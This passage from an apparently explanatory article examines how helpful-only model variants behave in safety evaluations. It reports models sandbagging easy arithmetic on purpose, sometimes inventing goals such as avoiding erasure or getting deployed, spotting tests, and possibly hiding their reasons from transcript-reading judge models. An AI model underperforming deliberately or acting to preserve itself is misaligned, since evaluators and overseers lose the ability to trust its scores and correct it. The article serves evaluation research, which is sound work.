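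- The second version did the same and also trained the model on synthetic documents based on the constitution, a technique called synthetic document fine-tuning.

Both versions reduced misalignment and regret and made the models more likely to obey a system prompt that told them to refuse. Compliance on StrongREJECT stayed high. The models still often agreed with delusions, although the training was meant to prevent this. All the models behaved worse when the researchers switched off their reasoning, so an evaluator who tests a model without reasoning can't rely on results obtained with reasoning on.

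The two versions of Haiku reasoned differently. After the first kind of training, the model often cited its constitution and wrote that a request needed "no safety deliberation". After the second, it almost never mentioned the constitution and went straight to the task. When the researchers asked this second version which kind of model it was, it still often wrongly described itself as trained to be harmless.

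Training on synthetic documents might only hide misalignment until something triggers it. Capability tests are a plausible trigger because they contain many harmful requests, so the researchers had the models answer StrongREJECT requests before asking them questions designed to reveal power-seeking. Misalignment rose slightly in the models trained on synthetic documents but stayed much lower than in the other helpful-only models. The researchers also searched informally for other triggers and found none that worked consistently.

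They also looked for hidden distress in their Qwen models, using probes that detect emotions in the activations. Harmful answers activated the guilt and desperation probes more than harmless answers did, but less than they activated the calm probe. The guilt and desperation signals might have been stronger if reluctance were making the models hold back on harmful questions, though a guilt probe is at best an indirect measure of effort.

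### Sandbagging on easy arithmetic

Sandbagging does more harm to a capability test than refusal does, because an evaluator can count refusals and correct for them. A model that can answer 60% of a test's questions but deliberately fails a quarter of its attempts scores 0.75 × 0.60 = 45%. Its compliance rate is still 100%, so the evaluator can't use that rate to correct the score.

Researchers measure sandbagging with questions that a model can certainly answer. The June 2026 study repeated a test that Meinke and colleagues designed in 2024, in which the model does easy arithmetic and reads a document implying that a high score will have bad consequences. In a similar test from *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024), the document is a set of developers' notes. According to the notes, if the model gets more than 5% of the arithmetic questions right,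 the developers will not deploy it and will erase its knowledge of the subject. In the control condition, a low score prevents deployment. A model that does worse in the first condition than in the second is probably sandbagging, since the arithmetic is no harder.

The June 2026 study ran its test with and without a goal in the system prompt that a high score would interfere with. With the goal, the helpful-only Opus 4.5 sandbagged much more often than the ordinary Opus 4.5. The other existing helpful-only models sandbagged about as often as their ordinary counterparts or less, so removing refusals does not generally increase sandbagging.

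The chains of thought suggest why the two versions of Opus differed. The helpful-only version openly put the assigned goal ahead of accuracy. This may have been a kind of obedience, since the system prompt conflicted with the arithmetic question and the model followed the system prompt. The ordinary version often recognised the set-up as a test and refused to go along with it. Its lower rate of sandbagging might therefore reflect skill at spotting tests more than honesty, and it could sandbag more in a situation that looked real.

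This is harder to settle for recent Claude models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's finding that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts from Claude Mythos 5.2 and 32% of those from Opus 5. In the post, cheema objects that Anthropic did not estimate how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

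Training on synthetic documents, one version of the remedy, made helpful-only models sandbag significantly more than either the ordinary models or the other helpful-only models, whether or not they were assigned a goal. When given a goal, they reasoned explicitly that doing the task well would hinder that goal. Without one, they occasionally invented a goal, such as getting deployed or avoiding the erasure of their knowledge. The study does not establish the cause. Perhaps a model with a more settled character also takes the goals in its situation more seriously. Anthropic uses synthetic documents about Claude's constitution to align its ordinary models, so the technique does not necessarily increase sandbagging.

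These findings have limited relevance to most capability tests, which don't assign a goal that a low score would serve. The invented goals are more worrying, because a model that has read about dangerous-capability testing during training doesn't need the evaluator to give it a document about thresholds. But the models were given the notes in all these experiments, and nobody has shown that these models sandbag without them.

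Anthropic checks for sandbagging by having a judge model read transcripts. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes the company's description of one check, which used 1,000 transcripts of dangerous-capability tests from several snapshots of the model, including a helpful-only one. The judge looked for refusals, deliberate inaccuracy, low helpfulness and any sign that the model had considered them. According to *Sandbagging*, a summary of the company's methods, 597 of the 1,000 transcripts in a later check of Claude Mythos Preview came from a helpful-only variant working on biology. If a judge found no cases among those 597, the true rate would probably be below 0.5%, but only for sandbagging that shows in the text. The models in the June 2026 study wrote down their reasons, but thezvi doubts that we can count on models to keep doing so.

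An evaluator can also run the altered model on easy questions with and without the test's usual instructions, to see whether something in those instructions lowers its score. This check doesn't depend on what the model writes, but it would miss a model that sandbags only on dangerous subjects.

### Can a compliant variant stand in for the released model?

In the June 2026 study, misalignment increased during compliance training and did not appear in the control with harmless data, so at least some of it came from the training. Different sets of compliance data also produced different amounts of misalignment, so they cannot all have revealed the same underlying character. These results give good reason to doubt that removing refusals reveals a model's real character, as Zhao and Dong imply when they propose using Jinx to observe "authentic behavior in the absence of alignment constraints".

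An imperfect stand-in for the released model is less of a problem in capability tests than in propensity tests. Unless the alteration taught the model something new, side effects such as residual refusal, flattery and sandbagging can only lower its capability score, so the evaluator at least knows the direction of the error. In propensity tests, the error can go in either direction, because a variant may do something more or less often than the released model. In the sandbagging results, for example, one helpful-only model sandbagged much more often than its ordinary version, while others did so about as often or less.

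Even the result of a direct comparison may not hold in another experiment. Wang and colleagues tested whether safety training protects a model against emergent misalignment. When they fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of bad advice, the helpful-only and safety-trained versions became misaligned to a similar degree. When they used reinforcement learning to reward bad advice in o3-mini, the helpful-only version became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained one. A researcher who tested only the helpful-only models would have overestimated the safety-trained version's misalignment in the second experiment, though not in the first.

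Refusals can hide a bad tendency as well as a dangerous skill. If the released model declines to take part in a scenario, an evaluator learns little about how it would have acted. A compliant variant can suggest what to look for, but the evaluator then has to find the behaviour in the released model or show that the alteration did not create it. Suppose the released model gives misaligned answers to 1% of a test's questions and the variant to 8%. If a copy trained on the same amount of harmless data also scores 1%, the compliance data account for most or all of the extra seven points. They may have added a new tendency or uncovered an old one. Making a second variant by another method would help determine which, because a tendency that already existed should appear in both variants.

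Sometimes the helpful-only model is the right one to study. Developers may use one for sensitive research, such as training new models with different values, because an ordinary model might resist the change. In that case, a helpful-only model's preference for fewer safety filters matters whether or not the released model shares it.

Anthropic tests different versions of a model to answer different questions. To test whether a model could run a covert influence campaign, it measured capability on a helpful-only version of Opus 5, which fell well below what such an operation needs, and separately checked that the fully trained model refused. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 states that evaluations use the final models unless it specifies otherwise. Outside testers may receive a version with harmlessness training, one without it, or both, and only testers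 with both can measure how far the two differ.
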